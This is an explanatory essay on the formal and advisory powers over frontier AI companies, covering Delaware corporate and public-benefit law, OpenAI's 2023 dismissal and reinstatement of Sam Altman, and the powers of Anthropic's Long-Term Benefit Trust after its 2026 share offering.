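# Formal powers and advisory roles in the oversight of frontier AI companies

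## What directors, shareholders, officers and advisers can each do

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each has people whose job, at least in part, is to keep the company's work safe, including directors, committee members, safety officers, outside reviewers and advisers. Some of them hold a formal power, meaning a right to make or block a decision under law, a charter, a contract or a binding policy. The rest hold advisory seats and can only give opinions, which the company is free to ignore. Titles don't reliably show which kind of role someone has, since a "council" or "committee" may hold formal power or only advise.

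Company law determines much of what directors, shareholders, officers and advisers can each do. For Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company, that is Delaware law, because both are incorporated there.

### The chain of authority

Shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive directs the staff and the spending. Under the central rule, the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, a board manages the company's business or supervises the people who do, unless the company's charter (its founding document) gives some of that power to someone else.

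Shareholders elect directors at an annual meeting. Under the default rules that accompany the Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*, the candidates with the most votes win. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove a director at any time, with or without cause, though they normally need cause if the board has staggered terms.

Shareholders can't give directors orders. *The Rights and Duties of Blockholder Directors* (Laster and Zeberkiewicz, 2014), by a Delaware judge and a corporate lawyer, describes a takeover fight in which the bidder, Air Products, got three of its nominees elected to the board of its target, Airgas. The three questioned the other directors, studied the figures, asked for outside lawyers and another financial adviser, and eventually agreed that the offer was too low. This was their job, because directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company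 and all its shareholders, whoever put them on the board. So a trust or a nonprofit that picks directors for their views on safety can replace them later, but it can't tell them how to vote.

A director acting alone also has little power, because a board acts by majority vote at a meeting and needs every member's written consent to act without one. Few boards run their companies day to day. They appoint officers, approve plans and monitor results, while the chief executive decides who works on what. The board's strongest tool is therefore dismissing the chief executive. A Delaware court called hiring, monitoring and firing the chief executive one of a board's most important tasks, according to *Appeal of Chancery Ruling on Ouster of CEO by Board* (Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog, 2013).

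The case behind that remark doesn't involve AI, but it shows the chain at work clearly. Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro, a Texas software company, in 1984, and in 2012 he was still its chief executive and held most of the voting power. The other four directors had lost patience with him. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company disputes, they gave him no warning because they feared what he might do in anger with his access to the code, cash and employees. At a regular board meeting that November, they told the finance chief and the general counsel to secure the bank accounts and intellectual property, then called Klaassen in and voted to remove him as chief executive.

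Seven months later Klaassen sued, and also used his shares to try to replace directors. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (Jacobs, 2014), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld his firing. The board did not have to tell him in advance what it would discuss at a regular meeting, and he had gone along with his removal for too long to contest it. His majority of the votes did let him change part of the board. The trial court allowed him to remove one of the directors who had fired him and elect one new director, but rejected his other changes because the charter and a shareholders' agreement had divided up the seats.

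### Parents, special shares, committees and observers

A nonprofit parent is at the top of this chain, as a shareholder. Its control depends less on the size of its stake than on the rights the charter gives its shares. Delaware law lets a charter give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and only holders of that class can then remove those directors without cause.

As a result, a party's control of a company can differ greatly from its share of ownership. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of OpenAI's commercial company but appoints and removes all of the company's directors. At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, although the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

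Only directors can belong to a board committee. The board can delegate nearly all of its authority to one, except the power to change the bylaws or settle matters that the law reserves for a shareholder vote. Such a committee could stop a product launch if the board had given it that power. A "safety committee" of employees or outside experts has only the authority that a policy, a contract or the charter gives it.

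Observers attend board meetings, read the board papers and usually join the discussion, but have no vote. Investors often ask for an observer seat. Wolf (2019), in *Rights and Obligations of Board Observers*, explains that almost everything about the role depends on the contract that creates it. Shareholders can't vote an observer out, and most practitioners think observers owe the company none of a director's duties. Zeberkiewicz (2014), in *Considerations in Drafting Board Observer Arrangements*, says this is because those duties come with control over the company's business, which observers don't have.

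Advisers have even less formal power. Delaware law gives their advice some weight by protecting directors who rely in good faith on a carefully chosen expert, even if the decision turns out badly. But this gives the adviser no right to be heard, let alone to make the final decision.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a form of for-profit company that Delaware introduced in 2013. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may consider the interests of employees, customers or the public only to the extent that doing so also benefits shareholders financially. *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* of the Delaware Code requires PBC directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named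 in the company's charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI in humanity's long-term interest, according to Morley, Berger and Simmerman's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

A PBC board that holds back a profitable model for safety reasons is therefore on firmer legal ground than an ordinary board would be. The statute uses the word "shall", but in practice the duty works more like a permission, because few people can enforce it. Directors owe no duty to the members of the public who are supposed to benefit. Only shareholders can sue over the balancing, and together they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At an unlisted company worth $100 billion, 2% means $2 billion of stock. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, so its shareholders need only $2 million worth.

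Even if a shareholder meets that requirement, a safe harbour protects directors. A director satisfies the duty if the decision was informed and disinterested, and was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Delaware's first ruling on the duties of PBC directors came only on July 29, 2026, and the court based it on this provision.

The company was MPower Financing, which lends to international students. Short of cash, it took a rescue loan from two existing lenders, who got the option to convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Full conversion would raise the lenders' stake from about 25% to about 85%, and other shareholders sued the committee of directors that had approved the deal. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must try to get shareholders the best price reasonably available, a rule known as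 *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook held that this rule can't apply to PBC directors, since the law requires them to balance price against the public benefit and the interests of other people affected. He then dismissed the suit. According to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026), the shareholders had challenged only the directors' search for a better price and had never alleged that the directors failed to inform themselves about the public benefit or the other people affected.

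Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, read the ruling as giving well-informed, disinterested boards significant protection and flexibility, and that seems right. At an AI company, it probably protects such a board whether it leans towards profit or towards safety. The plaintiffs in this case wanted more money, but the same safe harbour would presumably protect directors against a shareholder who complained that they had neglected the public benefit.

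In most other respects a PBC is like an ordinary company, including in who elects the board and how the board picks the chief executive. The company must report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but the board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress. The company doesn't have to make the report public unless its charter or bylaws require it. Since 2020, a PBC has no longer needed a supermajority shareholder vote to give up its PBC status.

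Anyone with enough bargaining power can get formal powers by contract. In addition to holding shares in a company with a public purpose, MPower's lenders signed a governance agreement that let them name a majority of the board and required their consent for mergers, new debt, charter changes and the hiring and firing of managers.

### Four powers and an advisory seat

The board's first power is to hire and fire the chief executive. School governors have the same power over a head teacher. They don't write the timetable, but the head knows they can end the appointment.

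A release veto is the power to delay or stop the deployment of a model. Delaware corporate law has no special rule for releasing AI models. Unless a charter, contract, policy or other law provides for a veto, a release is an ordinary business decision that the board may make itself or leave to the chief executive.

An information right is an enforceable claim to be told things or to see documents, such as a tenant's right to see the bills behind a service charge. A landlord who shares the bills voluntarily does not give the tenant this right. An audit right is stronger because it lets its holder check a company's statements against the company's records, systems and staff, as an accountant does by counting the boxes in a warehouse instead of accepting the stock list.

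Someone has budget authority if they can commit money, staff or computing power without further approval. A safety team whose leader must ask for each block of computing time lacks this authority, even if the company has promised the team generous resources.

An adviser may spot a problem and raise it with the company, but the company can either take the advice or go ahead anyway.

### Who gets to see what

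Directors have the strongest claim to information. A director may examine the company's books and "other corporate records" for any purpose reasonably related to the job. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company has to prove that the purpose is improper. Delaware judges have described the right as "essentially unfettered in nature". As Laster and Zeberkiewicz explain, it extends to material that management would prefer to withhold, and generally to legal advice that the board received during the director's time in office. Management also can't choose which directors receive the information.

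Directors' access to information has limits. A board can keep a director with a conflict of interest out of a discussion, and boards sometimes form a committee of everyone except an unwelcome colleague. When Laster and Zeberkiewicz wrote, courts had largely not addressed how far boards may go with this. Directors also have to keep sensitive information confidential. A director who represents a particular shareholder can generally share it with that shareholder, but not with outsiders. In 2012 a court found that a director had breached his duty of loyalty by telling a potential investor about the company's weak negotiating position. A director worried about a model can look at nearly all the company's information, but would take a legal risk by giving it to a journalist.

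Shareholders can see much less. They must make a written demand under oath, state a proper purpose, and describe the records they want with reasonable precision. Since March 2025 the law has also limited them, in most cases, to a list of formal documents such as minutes and board papers. The list does not include informal email, which shareholders had often requested, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025). To get anything more specific, a shareholder generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. An investor with doubts about a safety test might obtain the slides the board saw, with parts blacked out, but probably not the engineers' messages about the test.

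An observer sees what the contract provides for, usually the board papers, though a company may exclude observers from discussions of legal advice and other sensitive matters. An adviser has no right to information unless a contract grants it, and otherwise depends on what management chooses to send.

### Five questions for every case

1. **Where does the right appear in writing?** Changing a charter normally takes both the board and a shareholder vote. A contract binds whoever signed it, while a company can often rewrite its own policy without asking anyone.
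2. **Who can take it away?** A board that sets up a committee can usually dissolve it too, unless some outside agreement prevents this.
3. **Who appoints and removes its holder?** One of the directors who dismissed Klaassen lost his seat to Klaassen's votes.
4. **What does the holder get to see?** A person with a veto who reads only management's summary may never learn that there was something to stop.
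5. **Has anyone used it?** An unused power may mean that nothing has gone wrong, or that its holder would not dare. From outside, the two are hard to tell apart.

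## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." On November 17 the board fired him. Within five days he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him were leaving. Guest and Meaker (2023), in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, quote the philosopher Toby Ord's reply to Altman's remark: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad."

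### Six directors, four votes

A nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled everything OpenAI did. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm to raise money, and Microsoft later invested $13 billion in that arm. No investor, including Microsoft, could vote on who sat on the nonprofit's board. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) points out that OpenAI's mission took precedence over any obligation to make a profit for the investors and employees with stakes in the for-profit arm.

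Three of the board's six members ran the company: Altman, Greg Brockman (president and board chair), and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three worked elsewhere and held no OpenAI equity. Adam D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was a policy researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

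The board was very small for a company reportedly worth $80 billion. The BBC's *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos* reports that several directors had left over the previous few years, often citing conflicts of interest. Three of them left in 2023, and had they stayed, a majority would have required five votes instead of four.

OpenAI's bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of the board add or remove directors, according to The Economist's *OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*. The majority could act in writing, without a meeting or any warning. With six directors on the board, the three outside directors needed a fourth vote from one of the three executives, and Sutskever provided it.

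Sutskever later testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). After he took his complaints to the outside directors, they asked for supporting screenshots. He wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. He sent the memo only to the three outside directors, as a disappearing email. In his October 2025 deposition, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear."

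The four were not close allies. Sutskever said he had rarely spoken to Toner or McCauley that year. At one point he had supported removing Toner, who had published an article in October that criticized OpenAI and, as he remembered it, praised its rival Anthropic.

### From the dismissal to the deal

On Thursday, November 16, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026).

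The board told Altman he was dismissed on a video call around midday on Friday, minutes before announcing it publicly. Microsoft also had almost no notice. OpenAI's public statement (2023) said that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work, but gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chair but expected him to stay on as an executive. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers resigned after him.

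Over the weekend the company told employees that Altman's firing had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with its finances, business or safety practices, but they still did not know why he had been fired. Investors pushed for Altman's return, and the board began to discuss it with him.

At one meeting, Murati and other executives told the directors to explain the firing or resign within 30 minutes, or the executive team would quit, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. Sutskever recalled the executives arguing that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would go against its mission. He recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that this was not such a case. The directors also met Anthropic to discuss a merger in which Anthropic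 would take over OpenAI's leadership, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned it down.

Altman and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as mediator. Murati planned to rehire them both, but the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. The board said in a second statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but again gave no examples. In the early hours of Monday, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied that they were "directionally very bad."

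By Monday Microsoft was offering to hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research group, and Nadella had offered every OpenAI employee a job there. Employees then signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. Fortune (2023) counted more than 700 signatures that day from a staff of about 750. A later count was 745 out of 770, or 97%. Murati signed first. Sutskever, whose vote had made the firing possible, also signed and publicly apologized for his part in it.

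Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of existing shares, including employees' shares, at an $86 billion valuation of OpenAI. Altman's removal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned. Sutskever had $4 billion in vested shares at the time, according to TechYes (2026). He testified that he had not been worried about losing his equity.

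The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, November 21, and Altman returned as chief executive. D'Angelo kept his board seat, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever gave up theirs. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, became the third director. Microsoft got a board observer, as OpenAI confirmed the following week. Altman and Brockman stayed off the board for the time being, and Altman accepted an investigation into what had happened. The journalist Ronan Farrow, who later investigated the episode, said in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth* that the departing directors had made the investigation a condition of leaving.

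### The WilmerHale review

Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation and hired the law firm WilmerHale to carry it out. Its lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings. According to the summary, the old board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors and customers.

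According to the rest of the summary, WilmerHale found that the board's public statement had accurately described its reasons and that firing Altman was within its broad discretion, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted in a hurry, without telling key stakeholders in advance, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. They had expected the firing to ease the company's management problems and had not expected it to destabilize the company.

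The board gave Altman his seat back on the day of the summary, less than four months after the deal that had kept him off the board.

The review warrants caution because the two directors who commissioned it had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back, and because OpenAI released only a summary (OODA Loop, 2024). Farrow contrasted this with WilmerHale's investigations of the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, which produced published reports hundreds of pages long. Still, the summary included a finding that the old board had described its reasons accurately, which a summary written purely to clear Altman would be unlikely to include.

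WilmerHale's finding about safety rules out a popular story from the time, in which the board acted because it had seen a dangerous model. It doesn't show that the dismissal was unrelated to safety, because some of the alleged dishonesty was about safety. In 2024 Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Her account is compatible with WilmerHale's finding, since a board that can't believe what its chief executive says about safety has a safety problem even if no particular product worries it.

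### What the witnesses said in *Musk v. Altman*

Much of the detail about the firing became public through a lawsuit that Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and given it $38 million, filed in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit mission to enrich themselves. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay $150 billion to the nonprofit, and both men to be removed from their jobs. The court treated Altman's dismissal as relevant evidence, so several of the people involved had to describe it under oath.

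Toner testified that a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty and candor, had led to the firing, rather than any single act. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports that Toner learned about the launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. She also accused Altman of resisting the board's oversight and manipulating its processes. According to a trial report carried by SarkariForms, McCauley's deposition also indicated that the outside directors did not trust Altman.

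Murati said Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", as The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos* reports. But she said her concerns were entirely about management. Altman called the firing an "incredible betrayal", according to Quartz (2026). He conceded there had been "misunderstandings" but denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

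Sutskever's deposition did the most damage to the board's case. He didn't withdraw his view of Altman, but he admitted that he had checked very little of the memo. For example, its claim that the start-up incubator Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior came from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He had also relied on Murati for a complaint about whether a model had gone through the safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He called the process that led to the firing rushed and blamed the board's inexperience.

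None of this led to a ruling on whether the board had been right. On May 18, 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Musk said he would appeal.

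### Why the dismissal didn't last

The board had the legal power to fire Altman, contrary to Ord's conclusion that it couldn't. The firing took effect, and the board appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Even after Sutskever changed sides, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held three of the four remaining seats and could lawfully have stood by the decision.

OpenAI's directors would then have controlled a company with almost no employees. Before firing Klaassen, Allegro's directors had secured the company's bank accounts and intellectual property. Altman, unlike Klaassen, had no shareholder votes to call on, since a nonprofit has no shareholders, but he had the support of the staff. OpenAI's value lay largely in those employees, and the board couldn't stop them from leaving.

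Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to leave much more believable. An employee who quits alone loses a job, colleagues and perhaps a great deal of stock, but Nadella was offering to move everyone together, under the same boss, to a company that could afford them. Microsoft and OpenAI's other investors couldn't vote the directors out, but Microsoft could hire the staff. The columnist Matt Levine argued at the time that Microsoft's $13 billion gave it implicit control of OpenAI, according to another Fortune article (2023). "Control" is a bit strong, since Microsoft could neither prevent the firing nor reverse it on its own, though it didn't need to act alone when nearly all the staff backed Altman.

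The view that the board's power was empty has much to support it, but it doesn't explain why so many people turned against the board so quickly. The directors' own mistakes help explain that. In their letter, staff complained about "the process" of the firing. The directors never gave employees an example of what Altman had done, hadn't prepared Microsoft, and hadn't made sure that their interim chief executive would defend the decision.

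That last mistake may have done the most harm. Murati had supplied much of the evidence and could have told the staff so, but according to Toner, she showed no interest in doing this. Toner testified that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Some witnesses at the trial blamed bad legal advice for the board's handling of the firing, but governance experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause, according to *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026).

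The secrecy is easier to defend. Like Allegro's directors, Sutskever feared what the chief executive might do if warned. If the process had taken longer and more people had known about it, Altman might have organized his defense before the vote. But the board no longer needed surprise once it had announced the firing, and the directors still didn't explain themselves.

A good explanation from the board would probably not have stopped every employee from signing the letter. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she had signed because she feared that everyone would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. A list of Altman's alleged lies would not have removed that fear, but it might have dissuaded some of the others who signed. Murati's open support for the board might have dissuaded many more.

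Campbell's testimony also counts against the most favorable reading of the reversal, that the staff and investors rightly overruled a mistaken board. There is decent evidence that the board handled the decision badly. WilmerHale found that the board had made no full inquiry, and Sutskever admitted to relying on untested secondhand claims. But the 745 signatures are weak evidence that Altman had been honest with his directors. Most signatories had never seen the memo, many had shares to sell, and at least one signed mainly to keep the company from going to Microsoft. The two signatories who knew the evidence best, Murati and Sutskever, repeated their criticisms of Altman under oath.

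OpenAI had put a nonprofit in charge so that the mission would come before profit, but the people who reversed the board's decision to dismiss Altman included those with the most money at stake. They may have been right about him. However, the same pressure would have worked just as well against a careful board with a strong case, if the staff wanted to follow their boss and a rich company was ready to hire them.

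A board can prepare for this threat by lining up a successor whom the staff respect and who will defend the decision in public, talking to the main investor as soon as secrecy allows, and having its reasons ready to publish. In 2023 OpenAI's directors did none of these things well. Any future attempt will need more votes, because bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the approval of two-thirds of the commercial company's nonemployee directors to fire the chief executive, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026).

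## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust: choosing most of the directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a group of up to five people who own no Anthropic stock. It elects and can remove a majority of the company's directors. Anthropic's outside directors therefore shouldn't need an executive's vote to fire the chief executive, as OpenAI's did to fire Altman. Anthropic announced the Trust in September 2023, two months before the crisis at OpenAI. The Trust kept its majority through Anthropic's share offering in November 2026, but the company's founders gained large new powers in the same offering.

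### The design of 2023

The idea for the Trust goes back to 2021, when Anthropic wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the documents for an early funding round. The committee wasn't due to elect a director until 2023, and before then the company had lawyers look for weaknesses in the plan. Anthropic then amended its charter to create a new kind of stock, Class T, which only the Trust holds.

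Anthropic explained in its 2023 announcement that even in a public benefit corporation, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, which gives directors a strong incentive to put shareholders first. Through the Trust, most directors would answer to a shareholder with no financial interest in the share price. Anthropic expected the trustees to deal with extreme events rather than ordinary business. For example, they could make sure that its leaders have a reason to test models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market.

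According to Morley and colleagues, who helped design the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, the trustees would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised them a majority within four years. The delay gave Anthropic time to correct mistakes in an untested structure, and the company also thought young companies work better with fewer people to consult.

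The Trust is legally a "purpose trust", which has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. Its purpose is the same as Anthropic's. Because there are no beneficiaries to take neglectful trustees to court, someone else has to be able to enforce the trust. The trust agreement gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, but not to members of the public, for whose long-term benefit the Trust exists. The holding period presumably keeps out investors who buy shares just to challenge the trustees.

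Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors to one-year terms. Before appointing a successor, they must consult the company's directors and chief executive and consider their views. The chief executive can therefore influence, but not veto, the choice of trustees, who in turn choose most of his board.

### What changed with the share offering

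Anthropic's founders had no extra votes until 2026. The company wanted to help insulate them from outside shareholders once it went public, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. It then asked existing shareholders to approve a special class of stock for the founders, according to the same publication's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

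Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its prospectus for investors, the company has five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One vote per share on general matters, up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
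| T | The Trust (one share) | Electing and removing a majority of the directors | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Class F share always carries 50.1% of the total votes. If Class A shareholders have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion, and if Anthropic issues more Class A stock, the founders' Class F votes rise in proportion. The founders' Class A shares come to roughly a tenth of the company, based on the share counts in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, and could give away 98% without losing their say over the Class F share.

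The seven founders are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the share. If they can't agree, its votes follow the split among Class A shareholders, so the public's votes count most when the founders are deadlocked. Even then, Dario Amodei would vote more than his own shares, because two charities that own Anthropic stock have given him proxies that they can't revoke, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*.

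The founders' gain came mostly at the expense of other shareholders. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post based on the charter, the board had seven seats shortly before the offering. Common shareholders elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, investors holding preferred stock apparently elected Yasmin Razavi, and the Trust filled the other four seats. The founders now control the general vote that fills the three seats outside the Trust's control. Investors no longer have a seat of their own to fill, but the Trust still chooses a majority of the board.

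The Trust's power over the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under the rules of Nasdaq, where the company's shares trade. Controlled companies don't need an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The Trust is supposed to be independent of management, but its power has made it easier for an executive to help pick candidates for the board.

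### Replacing the chief executive on a seven-seat board

If the trustees conclude that Anthropic needs a new chief executive, they can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves or order the directors they elected to do it. They can explain their concerns to those four directors and, if some disagree, replace them with people more likely to be persuaded. The new directors might still disagree with the trustees after seeing the evidence, as the directors Air Products nominated to Airgas's board disagreed with Air Products.

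If all four Trust-elected directors favor dismissal and the other three oppose it, the motion passes 4 to 3. The four don't need a vote from the other three, whereas OpenAI's outside directors needed Sutskever's to remove Altman. Four directors are also enough for a quorum under Delaware's default rule, so the Amodeis and Razavi couldn't prevent the vote by staying away.

If one Trust-elected director leaves, the board can split 3 to 3, and a motion then fails because a tie isn't a majority. The three opposing directors could also stop the meeting from doing business by not attending, since three people don't make a quorum. The board was in this position for much of 2026. Jay Kreps, a Trust-elected director, resigned in May, presumably over a conflict of interest, and the Trust still hadn't replaced him in early October. The prospectus promises the Trust a majority of the board's "authorized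 members", a count that includes empty seats.

The trustees could solve this problem by filling the empty seat before the vote. They wouldn't need the founders' or investors' approval, but they would need a candidate ready to join a public company's board in the middle of a fight over its chief executive. They might also deadlock, because the Trust has had an empty seat too, and four trustees can split evenly.

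The charter in force before the offering let the chief executive break ties on the board if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. He would plainly have a conflict in a vote on removing him, but that wouldn't matter much, because a tied vote would leave him in the job.

The tie-break could matter a great deal in other votes. If management asked the board to approve a deal that the three remaining Trust-elected directors thought reckless, a 3 to 3 vote would stop it unless the tie-break gave Amodei a second vote to push it through. Shortly before the offering, loops expected Anthropic to amend the charter again before the sale closed. If the tie-break carried over into the new version, an empty Trust seat leaves the trustees unable to block management's proposals or pass their own.

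Even if dismissed, Amodei would keep considerable power. He would remain a director, because the founders control the election to his seat, and one of the seven people who decide how to vote the Class F share. Klaassen was in a similar position after Allegro's board fired him, and he used his votes to change part of the board. Amodei and his co-founders couldn't change the Trust's four directors through an ordinary election, so their best chance would be to overrule the Trust.

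### What trustees can demand and what they are told

Electing and removing directors is the trustees' only clear way to make Anthropic do something it doesn't want to do. Their other rights concern information.

The Class T stock entitles the trustees to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. According to loops, the charter's examples include transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. Transferring a model presumably means handing it to another organization rather than offering it to customers. The notice gives the trustees time to raise the matter with their directors, but no right to block the action.

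A separate agreement with the company goes further, letting trustees request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can withhold material for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding expense that clearly outweighs the benefit to the Trust. Trustees still have a much broader right to information than an ordinary shareholder has. A determined trustee could probably use it to obtain the results of a safety test, and perhaps the money to have an expert read them. But it isn't a full audit right because, as Morley and colleagues describe the agreement, it doesn't expressly let trustees inspect Anthropic's systems or question its engineers to find out whether the results are complete.

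Directors have a stronger claim to the company's records than trustees do, and can generally share what they learn with the shareholder they represent. A director whom the Trust elected may therefore be the best source for a trustee who has doubts about what management has provided.

The trustees also have influence that doesn't come from any formal right. When Anthropic announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee, it described the Trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders. The trustees reportedly encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of its Claude Mythos model in 2026. This advice may have made a difference, and a chief executive has good reason to listen to people who choose most of his board, but management could have rejected it. The *Public Benefit Report* (Anthropic, 2026) ends with a commentary by the Trust, which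 lets the trustees speak in public but gives them no power to make decisions.

None of these powers lets the Trust veto a release. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus explicitly denies the Trust and its trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, appears to contradict this by saying that the Trust can stop company decisions. Most likely, it means that the Trust's directors can stop decisions by voting together. If the two accounts do conflict, the prospectus deserves more weight because Anthropic is legally liable for serious misstatements in it.

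Anthropic (2026) described the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI" when it announced another new trustee. That is fair if it means a check on the people in charge, but management decides whether to release a particular model, under Anthropic's safety framework. The trustees have no veto, so to stop a release they would first have to learn of the problem, then persuade a majority of the directors to overrule management. If the directors they had chosen disagreed, the trustees would have to find new ones. This could take longer than the company needs to release the model.

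### The trustees and the directors they have chosen

The first five trustees came mostly from charities and research organizations. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Kanika Bahl led Evidence Action, another global health charity, and Zach Robinson was interim head of Effective Ventures US, a charity that supports projects linked to the effective altruism movement. Jason Matheny ran the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Only Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, was best known for research on making AI systems do what people intend.

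By October 2026, Shah was the only one of those five still serving. The other trustees were Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty.

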